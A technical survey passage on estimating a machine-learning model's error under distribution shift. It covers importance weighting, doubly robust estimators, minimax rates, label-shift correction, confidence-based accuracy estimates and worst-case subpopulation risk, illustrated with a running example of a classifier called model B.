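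Otherwise the weights have to be estimated from data. A standard method is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Qiu and colleagues use this method, as does *Minimax Optimal Two-Stage Algorithm for Moment Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Given 2,000 inputs from each distribution, the hard groups would contain about 400 source cases and 1,000 target cases. The classifier's odds that a hard case comes from the target would be 1,000 to 400, which is the correct weight of 2.5. This step needs target inputs but no target labels. Using a sample of m unlabelled target cases adds error, because the sample only approximates the target mix. For the regression estimate of B's error rate, this adds 0.01/m to the variance.

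By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the bias of the doubly robust estimate is at most the product of the typical errors of ŵ and μ̂. If both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), the bias shrinks faster than n^(−1/2) and becomes negligible next to the sampling error. With 10,000 cases, errors of 0.1 in both functions produce a bias of at most 0.01. Qiu and colleagues fit the functions on some of the data and evaluate the formula on the rest, rotating the parts so that every case is used for both. This allows them to use flexible methods such as random forests or neural networks.

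Whether errors of that size are achievable depends on how smooth the functions are and how many inputs they have. *Higher Order Estimating Equations for High-dimensional Models* (Robins, Li and colleagues, 2015) analyses this for a study in which some patients' outcomes are missing and the chance of a missing outcome depends only on recorded characteristics. The patients with observed outcomes are the source population, and all patients are the target. The weight is inversely proportional to the probability that a patient's outcome is observed.

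Let the weight function have s_w derivatives, let the conditional risk have s_μ derivatives, and let d be the number of inputs. The best error for fitting a function with s derivatives is of order n^(−s/(2s+d)). Multiplying the two errors shows that the doubly robust estimator reaches the parametric rate if

s_w/(2s_w + d) + s_μ/(2s_μ + d) ≥ 1/2.

When both functions are equally smooth, each needs at least d/2 derivatives. With ten inputs, that means at least five, which is a strong assumption about a model's errors.

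Robins and colleagues show that a more elaborate estimator needs only half as much smoothness. It estimates the remaining bias and subtracts it. Since this bias is an average of products of two errors, the estimator looks at pairs of cases, combining the error in the fitted outcome for one case with the error in the weight for the other. It does this through J basis functions, which approximate the two error functions. The part of the bias that the basis functions miss is of order J^(−(s_w+s_μ)/d), while the pairs add a variance of order J/n². Setting J = n keeps this variance at the ordinary level of 1/n, and the missed bias is then no larger than n^(−1/2) if

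(s_w + s_μ)/2 ≥ d/4.

The parametric rate also requires the density of the inputs to be smooth enough, because the method has to estimate it. Estimators that use larger sets of cases relax this requirement.

If the two functions are rougher than this, the best choice of J balances the bias against the variance, and the error shrinks as

n^(−(2s_w + 2s_μ)/(2s_w + 2s_μ + d)).

Robins and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no estimator converges faster over this class, even when the density of the inputs among observed cases is known. With ten inputs and one derivative for each function, the exponent is 2/7, so halving the error takes about eleven times as many cases. The ordinary doubly robust estimator has an exponent of 1/6, so halving its error takes 64 times as many. These estimators require choosing J, and the choice depends on smoothness, which nobody knows in practice. *Adaptive Estimation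 of Nonparametric Functionals* (2016) develops methods that adapt to unknown smoothness in this slow regime.

Confidence intervals are less reliable here than the estimates. If the assumed smoothness is wrong, the usual interval can be too narrow and centred on the wrong value, as Robins and colleagues warn. Double robustness does not solve this, because one correct function guarantees that the estimate converges but not at what rate. These concerns do not arise for the ten groups, because the tester estimates only ten error rates and ten weights.

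### Faster rates when the loss has no noise

More smoothness cannot improve the rate beyond n^(−1/2) when losses vary between cases with the same input. *Distributed nonparametric regression imputation for missing response problems with large-scale data* (2021) derives a lower bound for noisy responses by considering distributions in which no response is missing. The problem then reduces to estimating a normal mean, to which the two-point argument applies.

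Zhang and colleagues obtain faster rates by removing the noise. In their setting, each of n source inputs comes with the exact value f(x) of an unknown function, and the goal is the average of f^q over the target. The inputs lie in a d-dimensional unit cube. The class allows functions with s derivatives, where the function and its derivatives have finite p-th moments, and source densities between two positive constants. No weight may exceed a bound K. (Zhang and colleagues write this bound as B, which has nothing to do with model B.) For p ≥ 2 and q ≤ p ≤ 2q, with the target density known, they prove that the worst-case expected error of any estimator is at least of order

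K · c · n^max{−q(s/d − 1/p) − 1, −1/2 − s/d},

up to logarithmic factors, where c is the upper limit on the source density.

For the ordinary mean, q is 1 and p is 2. The two exponents inside the maximum are then equal, and with a uniform source, for which c is 1, the bound becomes

K · n^(−(1/2 + s/d)).

With two inputs and two derivatives, this is n^(−3/2), and halving the error takes only 1.6 times as many cases instead of four.

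The proof extends Le Cam's method from two distributions to two random collections of them. Zhang and colleagues use two kinds of function that are hard to estimate from n points. One is flat except for a sharp peak in a small region to which the target gives extra weight, and the other oscillates around a constant. A rough calculation for the oscillating functions explains the exponent. The n points divide the cube into about n cells, and within each cell a function with s derivatives can rise or fall by about n^(−s/d) undetected. If the directions are random, these deviations largely cancel, and their average over the n cells is smaller by a factor of √n.

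The doubly robust formula with known weights attains this rate up to logarithmic factors. It first fits f̂ to half of the data, leaving errors of order n^(−s/d), and then averages the weighted residuals w(f − f̂) over the other half. Each weighted residual is at most K times an error of order n^(−s/d), and averaging n/2 of them reduces the random error by a further factor of order √n.

Noise in the individual losses keeps the residuals from shrinking. Even if a tester knew exactly that B's error rate in the hard groups was 25%, each hard case would still have a loss of 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.1875 around that rate. If every hard case instead had a loss of exactly 0.25, one case per group would be enough to determine the group's average loss.

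Few evaluations meet the requirements for the faster rates. The loss of a deterministic model has no noise if each input has one correct answer, but a loss that jumps between 0 and 1 is not smooth, and with s = 0 the formula gives the parametric rate n^(−1/2). A model that approximates a physical simulation is more likely to meet the requirements when the loss is the squared distance between its output and the simulator's, and both outputs vary smoothly with the input.

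In simulations, Zhang and colleagues used a random forest for the first stage and repeated each experiment 100 times. They increased the largest weight from 1 to about 23 by moving the centre of the target distribution from 0.2 to 0.8 on a unit interval. The two-stage estimator's error grew with the shift. A simple Monte Carlo estimator was more accurate without a shift, but the two-stage estimator was more accurate and more stable under larger shifts.

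### Weights without an upper limit

The bound K on the weights can be very large, or may not exist, even when the two distributions look similar. One remedy is to cap the weights by replacing every weight above a threshold T with T. Capping them at 2 would lower the importance-weighted estimate of B's error rate from 0.15 to 0.125. The doubly robust estimate falls less because the cap affects only the residuals. It is 0.146 with the moderately wrong error rates of 21% and 6% from the table and weights that are correct apart from the cap.

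Zhang and colleagues choose T to balance the bias from capping against the variance from large weights. Let r(n) be the rate for bounded weights, and suppose that the probability of a weight above T is at most T^(−k). The bias is then of order T^(−k) and the random error is of order T · r(n). The two are equal when T = r(n)^(−1/(k+1)), which gives a total error of order r(n)^(k/(k+1)). This error no longer depends on K, but it shrinks more slowly than r(n). For r(n) = 1/n and k = 2, it is of order n^(−2/3). Since k and the smoothness of f are unknown in practice, Zhang and colleagues suggest trying a grid of thresholds.

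They also claim that estimating the weights from m unlabelled target cases adds only an error of order m^(−1/2). This looks too optimistic. A cap limits the size of the errors in the fitted weights but does not make them shrink, and by the product formula, any part of them that is correlated with the errors in f̂ remains after averaging. Capping alone justifies only a bound of T times the error in f̂, which is larger than the claimed rate by a factor of √n. Even if the claim holds, the m^(−1/2) term removes most of the gain from a noiseless loss, since keeping an error of order 1/n with 1,000 labelled cases would require about a million unlabelled ones.

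Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, studies an estimator that avoids fitting weights. It assigns each unlabelled target case the loss of the most similar source case and averages the results. A source case that is the nearest neighbour of many target cases counts many times, so the method weights source cases implicitly. Viel's central condition is that the mean squared weight E_P[w²], which also determines the effective sample size, is finite. Earlier theory usually assumed that inputs fill a bounded region and that the source density never approaches zero there.

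Document lengths illustrate the difference. Suppose they follow an exponential distribution, with a mean of 1,000 words under P and a longer mean under Q. The weight then grows without limit as documents get longer. If θ is the source mean divided by the target mean, the mean squared weight is θ²/(2θ − 1) when θ exceeds 1/2. At a target mean of 1,667 words, it is 1.8, and the effective sample size is 56% of the nominal size. At a target mean of 1,818 words, the effective sample size falls to a third of the nominal size. The mean squared weight is infinite when the target mean is 2,000 words or more.

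If the condition holds, along with a similar one on the tails and some regularity of the densities, the mean squared error of matching is at most of order

1/m + 1/n + n^(−min(1, 2s/d)),

where s, at most 1 here, measures the smoothness of μ. The estimator therefore has the parametric rate for one or two inputs if μ changes at a bounded rate (s = 1). For more inputs, Viel fits a polynomial to several neighbours, which restores the parametric rate if μ has at least d/2 derivatives.

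Viel also proves that poor overlap slows down every estimator. The lower bound allows normally distributed noise in the labels and replaces the finite mean squared weight with a weaker requirement,

∫ q(x)²/p(x)^γ dx < ∞,

where p and q are the densities of P and Q and γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the integral is the mean squared weight. Over the class with exponent γ, the mean squared error of any estimator is at least of order 1/(n^γ (log n)²). The typical error therefore shrinks no faster than n^(−γ/2), apart from the logarithm. If γ is 1/2, halving the error takes about sixteen times as many cases. Extra derivatives of μ do not help, which sets this result apart from those of Robins and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, where smoothness improves the rate.

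In the document example, a target mean of 2,500 words satisfies the requirement for any γ below 0.8. Of 10,000 source documents, on average only one is longer than about 9,200 words, compared with 2.5% of target documents. Overlap holds in the strict sense, since documents of every length can occur under P, but the sample gives almost no information about the model's loss on that 2.5%. Halving the share of target documents beyond the sample's range takes nearly six times as many source documents.

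### Adding a few labelled target cases

Suppose the tester can also label 200 cases drawn from Q. The average loss on these cases alone estimates B's error rate on Q with a standard error of 0.0252. Qiu and colleagues derive the smallest large-sample variance that any regular estimator can achieve from labelled source and target cases together under covariate shift. In the example, the best estimator pools the two samples to estimate the error rate in each group and uses the 200 target cases to estimate the group proportions. Its standard error is 0.0123, about the same as 850 labelled target cases alone would give.

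The gain is largest when source cases greatly outnumber target cases at the inputs that matter and most of the variation in the loss remains after fixing the input. Both conditions hold for B. If the input almost determined the loss, the uncertainty would come mainly from the target's mix of inputs, and source cases carry no information about that mix.

Unlike the plain average of target losses, the combined estimate depends on fitted functions. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under covariate shift, an estimator cannot avoid this dependence and still gain precision from the source data. If an estimator stays approximately normal around the true risk, with an error of order n^(−1/2), whatever functions the tester plugs in for the weights and the conditional risk, then it has the same large-sample variance as the plain average.

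Labelled target cases can also be used to test whether the labels have changed. Qiu and colleagues propose a specification test, which here compares the combined estimate with the average over the target cases alone. If covariate shift holds, the two should differ only by sampling error. With 200 target cases, the difference has a standard error of about 0.022, so differences of up to 0.043 are compatible with chance at the usual 95% level. The test would usually miss a change in the labels that raised B's error rate from 15% to 17%.

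## What cannot be estimated without target labels

The specification test compares two estimates of B's error rate, and both use labelled cases from Q. A tester who has only unlabelled target inputs cannot run it and has to assume that covariate shift holds. If that assumption is false, collecting more unlabelled inputs may never reveal it.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose every case has one of two labels and half of the target population comes from B's hard groups. In the first world, covariate shift holds and B errs on 15% of target cases. In the second world, every target label is flipped, so B errs on 85%. The source population and the target inputs are the same in both worlds, so a tester's n labelled source cases and m unlabelled target inputs have the same distribution in either one.

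In terms of the two-point method, the total variation distance between the worlds is 0 for every n and m. Any estimate θ̂ satisfies

|θ̂ − 0.15| + |θ̂ − 0.85| ≥ 0.70.

Since θ̂ has the same distribution in both worlds, its expected errors in the two worlds add up to at least 0.70, so at least one of them is 0.35 or more.

Without any restriction on the target labels, the error rates in the two worlds can be as far apart as 0 and 1, because every label could match the model's prediction in one world and none in the other. Any estimator therefore has a worst-case expected error of at least 1/2. Always answering 0.5, whatever the data, achieves this bound, so the minimax risk is 1/2 however large n and m become.

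A tester might instead assume that the labels changed little enough that B's error rate in each group moved by at most 2 percentage points. B's error rate on Q then lies between 13% and 17%. Worlds at the two ends of this range still produce identical data, so no estimator can have a worst-case error below 2 points. The covariate-shift estimate of 15% comes close to this limit because it is off by at most 2 points plus sampling error.

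*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without assumptions about the classifier, labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs determine its target accuracy only if they also determine how labels relate to inputs under the target distribution Q. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible predictor for the target, so no single method works for every kind of shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on label-free estimates has relied mainly on strong assumptions about where the shift originates.

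### Label shift

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data 0.1% of patients had pneumonia, but in January the model flags 5% of patients. Label shift would mean that pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on X-rays. The label shift assumption suits problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Covariate shift suits this case less well, because a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an outbreak than at other times.

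Label shift makes it possible to recover the new prevalence from the model's own predictions. A prediction depends on the label only through the input. If the inputs for each label stay the same, the true-positive rate (the share of positive cases that the model flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of negative cases that it flags) stay the same too. With target prevalence π, this gives

share flagged = true-positive rate × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π),

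π = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

Suppose a model has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 on the source data, and flags 45% of target cases. Then the proportion of positives in the target is π = (0.45 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.5. The model is right on 80% of positive cases and 90% of negative ones, so its target accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85.

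With more than two labels, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations,

C w = q̂, so w = C⁻¹ q̂.

Here C is the confusion matrix, which lists the share of source cases with each combination of prediction and label. The vector q̂ lists the share of target cases with each prediction. Each entry of w is a label's share of target cases divided by its share of source cases. In the example, if 20% of source cases are positive, w is 2.5 for positive cases and 0.625 for negative ones. Weighting the source cases by these ratios gives an accuracy of 0.85, as before.

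The method requires that every target label occur in the source data and that C be invertible. With two labels, C is not invertible if the model flags positive and negative cases equally often. If the two rates are close, small errors in the share flagged cause large errors in the estimates. For example, if a model flags 10% of positive cases and 5% of negative ones, an error of one percentage point in the share flagged moves the estimated prevalence by 20 points and the estimated accuracy by 17. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes two alternatives that use the model's predicted probabilities. One builds the confusion matrix from these probabilities instead of hard predictions, and the other uses them to estimate w by maximum likelihood.

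Whether label shift holds is a separate question from how well the correction works. Suppose the model's only input is a positive or negative test result, which it outputs as its prediction. Every row of the table is then consistent with the same source data, in which 20% of cases are positive, and with the model flagging 45% of target cases.

| What happened between source and target | Target prevalence | Target accuracy |
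|---|---|---|
| Label shift: results given disease status stayed the same | 50% | 85% |
| Covariate shift: disease status given the result stayed the same | 33% | 82% |
| A new strain lowered the true-positive rate to 0.6 | 70% | 69% |

Some data can rule out label shift. If the model flagged 85% of a large target sample, the formula would give an impossible prevalence of 107%. In this example, any flagged share between 10% and 80% would give a possible prevalence, so this check could not rule out label shift.

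### How accurate the label shift correction can be

Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem*, derive minimax rates for training a new classifier for the target. They measure its excess risk, which is how much more often it errs than the best possible classifier. With d inputs, class densities of smoothness s (at most 1 here) and a constant b that is larger when fewer cases are ambiguous, the rate is

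max{ n^(−2s/(2s+d)), 1/m }^((1+b)/2).

The first term comes from estimating how the inputs are distributed within each class, and shrinks slowly when there are many input variables. The second comes from estimating the target's label proportions. If the m target cases were labeled, the first term would depend on n + m instead of n, and the second would not change.

Evaluating a fixed model is easier because it does not require the class densities. The correction uses only two error rates and a share of predictions, and a tester can estimate all three at the parametric rate. Maity and colleagues note that the part of their squared-error rate due to label proportions is of order 1/n or 1/m, whichever is larger. Lipton and colleagues had already bounded the squared error of the weights by a similar expression, with extra logarithmic factors and a factor that grows as C approaches a singular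 matrix.

For the accuracy of a fixed model, the error is therefore of order n^(−1/2) + m^(−1/2), provided the true-positive and false-positive rates stay a fixed distance apart. The two-point method shows that no estimator has a better rate in general. If the true-positive rate rises by a small δ and the prevalence falls just enough to keep the share flagged at 45%, the accuracy rises by about 0.57δ. The distribution of target predictions stays the same, so only the n source cases can reveal the change. If instead the prevalence changes by δ and the error rates stay fixed, only the m target cases can reveal the change.

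With 2,000 labelled source cases, 400 of them positive, and 1,000 unlabelled target cases, the estimated accuracy of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.012. Nearly all of that error comes from the source data, mostly from having only 400 positive cases.

### A few variables move together with the label

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) weakens the label shift assumption. In its sparse joint shift model, the joint distribution of the label and a small set of input variables can change in any way, but the distribution of the remaining inputs given the label and that set must stay the same. Label shift is the special case in which the set is empty.

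If the tester knows that only the joint distribution of age and label changed, they can apply the confusion-matrix correction separately at each age. Suppose the true-positive and false-positive rates are 0.8 and 0.1 in both of two age groups, and the model flags 66% of older and 45% of younger people in the target. The correction gives prevalences of 80% and 50%. A correction that pools the ages can be wrong if the model detects the disease better in one group, because the share of older people among the sick has changed.

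The tester usually does not know which variables shifted. Chen and colleagues search for a small set of variables and a weight function that depends only on those variables and the label, chosen so that the weighted source inputs match the target inputs. Checking which variables' own distributions changed can miss the relevant ones. In a simulation with COVID-19 test data, they raised the positive rate from 40% to 80% among older people and to 50% among younger ones. This changed the distributions of most variables but not that of age, yet the search still identified age. It estimated an accuracy drop of 16.7 points, close to the true 15.5, while the label shift correction gave 26.3 and a covariate shift method gave 1.6.

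The table shows the typical (root mean square) error of the estimated accuracy change on real data, in percentage points.

| Task and shift | Sparse joint shift, continuous version | Sparse joint shift, discrete version | Label shift correction | Covariate shift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, between US states | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, between US states | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
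| Insurance, between years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The continuous version had the smallest error on all three tasks, though the discrete version was slightly worse than the label shift correction on the insurance data.

The assumption determines a unique answer only if the variables that stay fixed distinguish the labels well enough, meaning that their distributions under the different labels are linearly independent. This condition is the counterpart of an invertible confusion matrix, and it must hold for every candidate set of moving variables. If more than half of the variables may move, the true set and a rival set can together include all of them, so no variable is left to distinguish the two explanations. Chen and colleagues also found that errors often grew as more variables moved. The estimate still depends on an untested assumption, because it cannot be confirmed from the unlabelled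 data that few variables moved.

### Estimates from the model's confidence

Many classifiers output a confidence with each prediction. A classifier is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the cases to which it assigns 80% confidence, and so on for every other level. If it is calibrated on the target, its average confidence there equals its accuracy. Using average confidence to estimate accuracy without target labels therefore means assuming calibration, because checking it requires those labels. Garg and colleagues note that networks calibrated on source data rarely stay calibrated on new data.

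Average thresholded confidence does not require the confidence values to be correct. The tester chooses a threshold so that the share of source cases with confidence below it equals the model's source error rate. The estimated target error rate is the share of target cases below the same threshold. For model B, the threshold would put 9% of source cases below it, and if 15% of target cases fell below it, the estimate would be 15%.

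The table gives the average absolute error, in percentage points, of three methods after calibration on source data. The disagreement method trains the model twice and estimates the error rate as the rate at which the two versions disagree.

| Target data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet photographs, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
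| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| New kinds of object within known classes (Entity-13) | 21.6 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| New kinds of object within known classes (Nonliving-26) | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate method in every row, but its average error ranged from less than one percentage point to 18. The largest errors occurred when the target contained subpopulations absent from the training data. An estimate of B's 15% error rate from 200 labelled cases has a standard error of 2.5 points, regardless of the shift.

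A simplified version of an example from Garg and colleagues shows why the method can both work and fail. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 3, the model errs on every input below 1, and its confidence grows with the distance from 1. The source error rate is one third, so the threshold marks the third of inputs between 0.5 and 1.5 as low-confidence. Only half of these are errors, but the confident errors below 0.5 offset the correct answers between 1 and 1.5.

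If target inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the error rate and the estimate from thresholded confidence are both 50%. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1.2, the error rate is 83% but the estimate is only 58%, because most of the uncertain correct answers are on inputs above 1.2. Labels relate to inputs in the same way throughout this example, so importance weighting would give the correct error rate. Thresholded confidence gives the same estimate in the two worlds with opposite labels, as any method without target labels must.

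### Bounds that add a term for changed labels

Another approach is to bound the target error from above under both covariate and concept shift. An older kind of bound is the source error plus a term for the change in inputs and a term for the average difference between source and target labels at the same input. That difference is undefined when source and target cover different inputs, so *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) instead compares labels at pairs of nearby inputs, one from each population.

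*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* states the resulting bound as

target error ≤ source error + L_h L′ S_X + L S_Y.

S_X measures the average distance source inputs have to move to match the distribution of target inputs, with a small extra term that makes the matching unique. S_Y is the average distance between the source and target label distributions across the matched pairs. L_h limits how fast the model's output changes with its input, and L′ and L limit how fast the loss changes with the output and the label. All three must be finite, which excludes models whose output jumps between 0 and 1 and favours those that output probabilities.

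A tester can estimate S_X from unlabelled inputs, but estimating S_Y requires labels from both populations, because S_Y is the average distance between the labels of matched cases. Without target labels, the tester has to use the largest possible value of S_Y. For two labels and absolute loss, this value is 1, which makes the bound uninformative. With a random sample of labelled target cases, the tester can estimate the target error directly by averaging the losses.

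The bound may still help explain a failure once labels are available. In an enzyme stability task that used 60 enzyme families as the source and 120 others as targets, most of the estimated bounds were slightly above the actual errors, and the label term was large. On PACS, a set of images in different artistic styles, the bound was looser but followed the same trend as the error.

Noisy labels inflate the estimate of S_Y. Suppose 90% of cases at some input have label 1 in both populations. The true distance between the label distributions is 0, but two randomly drawn labels differ 18% of the time, so the estimate at that input is 0.18. Collecting more cases does not remove this bias.

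### What labelled target cases add

A few target labels are enough to tell a world in which B errs on 15% of cases from one in which it errs on 85%. A tester who grades nine target cases, and picks the 85% world if B errs on most of them and the 15% world otherwise, is right more than 99% of the time. Telling error rates of 13% and 17% apart, with a 5% chance of error in each world, takes about 860 labelled cases. Whatever the shift, the average loss on labelled target cases converges at the parametric rate if the loss lies between 0 and 1.

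Labelled target cases can also show why performance fell. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts employment, trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland, where its accuracy drops from 70% to 61%. There may be enough Maryland labels to evaluate the model but too few to train a new one. The tester then wants to know whether accuracy dropped because the mix of people is different or because their characteristics relate differently to employment.

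To compare the two states at the same inputs, Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S that gives most weight to inputs common in both populations. Its density is proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are the source and target densities. With μ_P and μ_Q as the conditional risks in source and target, the change in expected loss is

E_Q[R] − E_P[R] = (E_S[μ_P] − E_P[μ_P]) + E_S[μ_Q − μ_P] + (E_Q[μ_Q] − E_S[μ_Q]).

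The first and third terms change only the input distribution, while the middle term changes only the conditional risk.

Suppose half of the target cases come from B's hard groups, where B's error rate has risen from 25% to 35%, while its error rate in the easy groups is still 5%. B's overall error rate then rises from 9% under P to 20% under Q. The hard groups make up about 32% of the shared distribution, and the 11-point increase divides as follows.

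| Term | Contribution | Possible remedy if the term is large |
|---|---|---|
| Hard inputs that the source also contains become more common | 2.3 points | Reweight the source data and retrain |
| Labels relate differently to shared inputs | 3.2 points | Label more target cases, or find additional input variables |
| Performance is worse on inputs that are more typical of the target | 5.5 points | Collect and label more cases of those kinds |

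The split depends on the choice of S. The change in conditional risk would account for 5 points if the tester averaged it over the target distribution instead of S, and 2 points if the tester used the source distribution. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary, but found that their qualitative conclusions did not depend much on which shared distribution they used.

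Attributing a drop to its causes also takes more labels than detecting it. With 2,000 labelled source cases, 200 labelled target cases and known group sizes, the overall increase of 11 points has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The middle term of 3.2 points has a standard error of 2.3, which is too large to establish that the labels changed. With 2,000 labelled target cases, its standard error falls to about 1.0.

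## Worst performance over subpopulations of a given size

Until a tester knows which population the model will serve, they have only graded cases from P and must decide which shifts to guard against. The worst-case subpopulation risk W_α is the model's highest risk over all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of P and differ from P only in the distribution of the core attributes Z. For model B, it is 15% at α = 0.40 and 25% at α = 0.20, but those figures assume ten known groups with known error rates. With attributes such as age, income or location, there are far too many subpopulations to check one by one.

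### The average of the worst share

A subpopulation with share at least α has a likelihood ratio w that never exceeds 1/α. Since w averages 1 under P, any number η satisfies

E_Q[μ] = η + E_P[w(μ − η)] ≤ η + (1/α) E_P[(μ − η)₊],

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The inequality ignores the cases with μ below η, which could only lower the sum, and gives all other cases the largest possible weight. It holds for every allowed Q and every η, so even the smallest value of the right-hand side is an upper bound on W_α.

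The bound is exact when η is the (1 − α)-quantile of μ, the cut-off that separates the worst share α of cases from the rest. The subpopulation made up of those cases has weight 1/α above the cut-off and 0 below it, so neither step loses anything. This gives the dual formula that Li and colleagues use:

W_α = inf over η of { η + (1/α) E_P[(μ(Z) − η)₊] }.

The formula replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number. It also shows that W_α is the average conditional risk of the worst share α of the population. In finance, this quantity is called conditional value-at-risk and is a standard measure of portfolio risk.

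For model B at α = 0.40, the cut-off is 0.05 and the formula gives 0.05 + (0.2 × 0.20)/0.40 = 0.15. Other values of η give larger results, such as 0.175 at η = 0.10. The easy groups, 80% of the population, all lie exactly at the cut-off, so the worst subpopulation consists of the two hard groups and a quarter of the easy cases. Ties like this one matter for estimation.

### Conditional risk is never observed

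If the tester knew μ(Z) for each case, they could estimate W_α by sorting the cases by μ and averaging μ over the top share α. But the data contain only the loss R on each case. Sorting by R would pick out the errors, which for B at α = 0.20 gives an estimate of 45% instead of 25%.

The tester therefore has to estimate μ first, and errors in that estimate carry over to W_α. If model A errs on 10% of cases in each of ten groups, and the tester has 200 graded cases per group, the observed error rates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. The two highest observed rates average about 12.7%, so A appears to do worse on a fifth of the population even though its true error rate is the same in every group.

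Using separate data for the two steps removes this bias. The tester finds the two groups with the highest error rates on one half of the data, then measures their error rates on the other half. For A, the second measurement averages 10%, because those groups looked worst through bad luck, which does not carry over to new cases.

### Fitting, ranking and correcting

Li and colleagues extend this idea to any set of attributes. Their method divides the graded cases into K folds and uses each fold in turn as the held-out fold:

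1. On the other folds, fit a function μ̂ that predicts the loss R from Z by minimising squared error. Any regression method will do, including a neural network.
2. On the same folds, find q̂, the (1 − α)-quantile of μ̂. This step needs only the attributes, so cheap ungraded cases can help.
3. On the held-out fold, put μ̂ into the dual formula, which gives the plug-in estimate.
4. Add a correction, the average over the held-out fold of τ̂(Z)(R − μ̂(Z)), where τ̂ is 1/α if μ̂(Z) is at least q̂ and 0 otherwise.

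The final estimate is the average over the K folds. Statisticians call this rotation, which Qiu and colleagues also use, cross-fitting.

If exactly a share α of the held-out cases lies above the cut-off, the plug-in estimate is the average of μ̂ over those cases, and the correction is the average of R − μ̂ over the same cases. Adding the two cancels μ̂ and leaves the average observed loss of the selected cases. The corrected estimate therefore uses the fitted function μ̂ only to select the worst cases, and measures how bad they are from their held-out losses.

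Suppose a model's conditional risk is spread evenly between 0 and 20% across the population. The worst fifth of the population then has an average error rate of 18%. The table shows the estimates from a very large held-out sample.

| Error in the fitted risk | Plug-in estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 18% |
| 2 points too high everywhere | 20% | 18% |
| Halfway between the true risk and the average | 14% | 18% |
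| 2 points too high or too low, at random | 18.5% | 17.5% |

The correction removes even large errors if they don't change the ranking of cases. Random errors do change the ranking, so some of the selected cases do not belong to the worst fifth. The effect of these errors is second order, meaning it shrinks roughly with the square of their size. Reducing them from 2 points to 1 would leave the corrected estimate off by only 0.125 points.

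The remaining error always makes the model look better than it is, because the selected cases form a subpopulation of share α, and no such subpopulation has a higher average risk than the worst one. Apart from sampling error and small differences in the cut-off, the corrected estimate therefore cannot exceed W_α on average. This matters most when μ̂ ranks cases poorly. If μ̂ does not separate B's hard groups from its easy ones, it selects an arbitrary fifth of the population, and the estimate is near 9% instead of 25%.

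In the 2021 conference version of the work, Li and colleagues used the plug-in estimate with sample splitting, without the correction. In the later version, they still estimate the certificate α* from the plug-in formula, by searching for the share at which the estimated risk crosses the acceptable loss.

### When the estimate converges at the parametric rate

Li and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for the corrected estimate. In large samples its error is approximately normal with a standard deviation of σ/√n, where

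σ² = (1/α²) Var[(μ − q)₊] + Var[τ(R − μ)].

Here q is the true cut-off, and τ is 1/α above q and 0 below it. The first term comes from the random mix of attributes in the sample, and the second from the variation in losses among cases with the same attributes. The tester can estimate both and form a confidence interval in the usual way.

For the model whose risk is spread evenly between 0 and 20%, 2,000 graded cases give a standard error of 0.7 points for the average error rate, 1.9 points for the worst fifth, and 4.0 points for the worst twentieth. Nearly all of the increase comes from the second term, because only the selected cases contribute to it. The worst twentieth has a quarter as many cases as the worst fifth, so its standard error is about twice as large.

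The theorem has three main conditions. The variance of the loss given Z must be bounded. The errors in the fitted risk μ̂ and the cut-off q̂ must both shrink faster than n^(−1/3). The distribution of conditional risk must have a positive density at the cut-off, which rules out ties there.

The condition on μ̂ is stricter than the n^(−1/4) rate that was sufficient for the doubly robust estimator on a known target, and it applies to the largest error over all values of Z instead of the typical error. With d attributes and a conditional risk with s derivatives, the largest error of the best possible fit is of order n^(−s/(2s+d)), up to a logarithmic factor. The condition then requires s to exceed d, so ten continuous attributes would require more than ten derivatives, whereas five were enough for the doubly robust estimator with equally smooth functions.

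A rough calculation suggests that an error in μ̂ of order n^(−1/4) would be small enough here too. If μ̂ is never off by more than ε, it can misplace only cases whose true risk is within about 2ε of the cut-off. These cases make up a share of the population of order ε, and misplacing each one adds an error of order ε, so the bias is of order ε²/α. The proof by Li and colleagues uses a looser bound on the misplaced share, of order n^(−1/6), and multiplies it by the error in μ̂. That product falls below n^(−1/2) only if the error in μ̂ shrinks faster than n^(−1/3).

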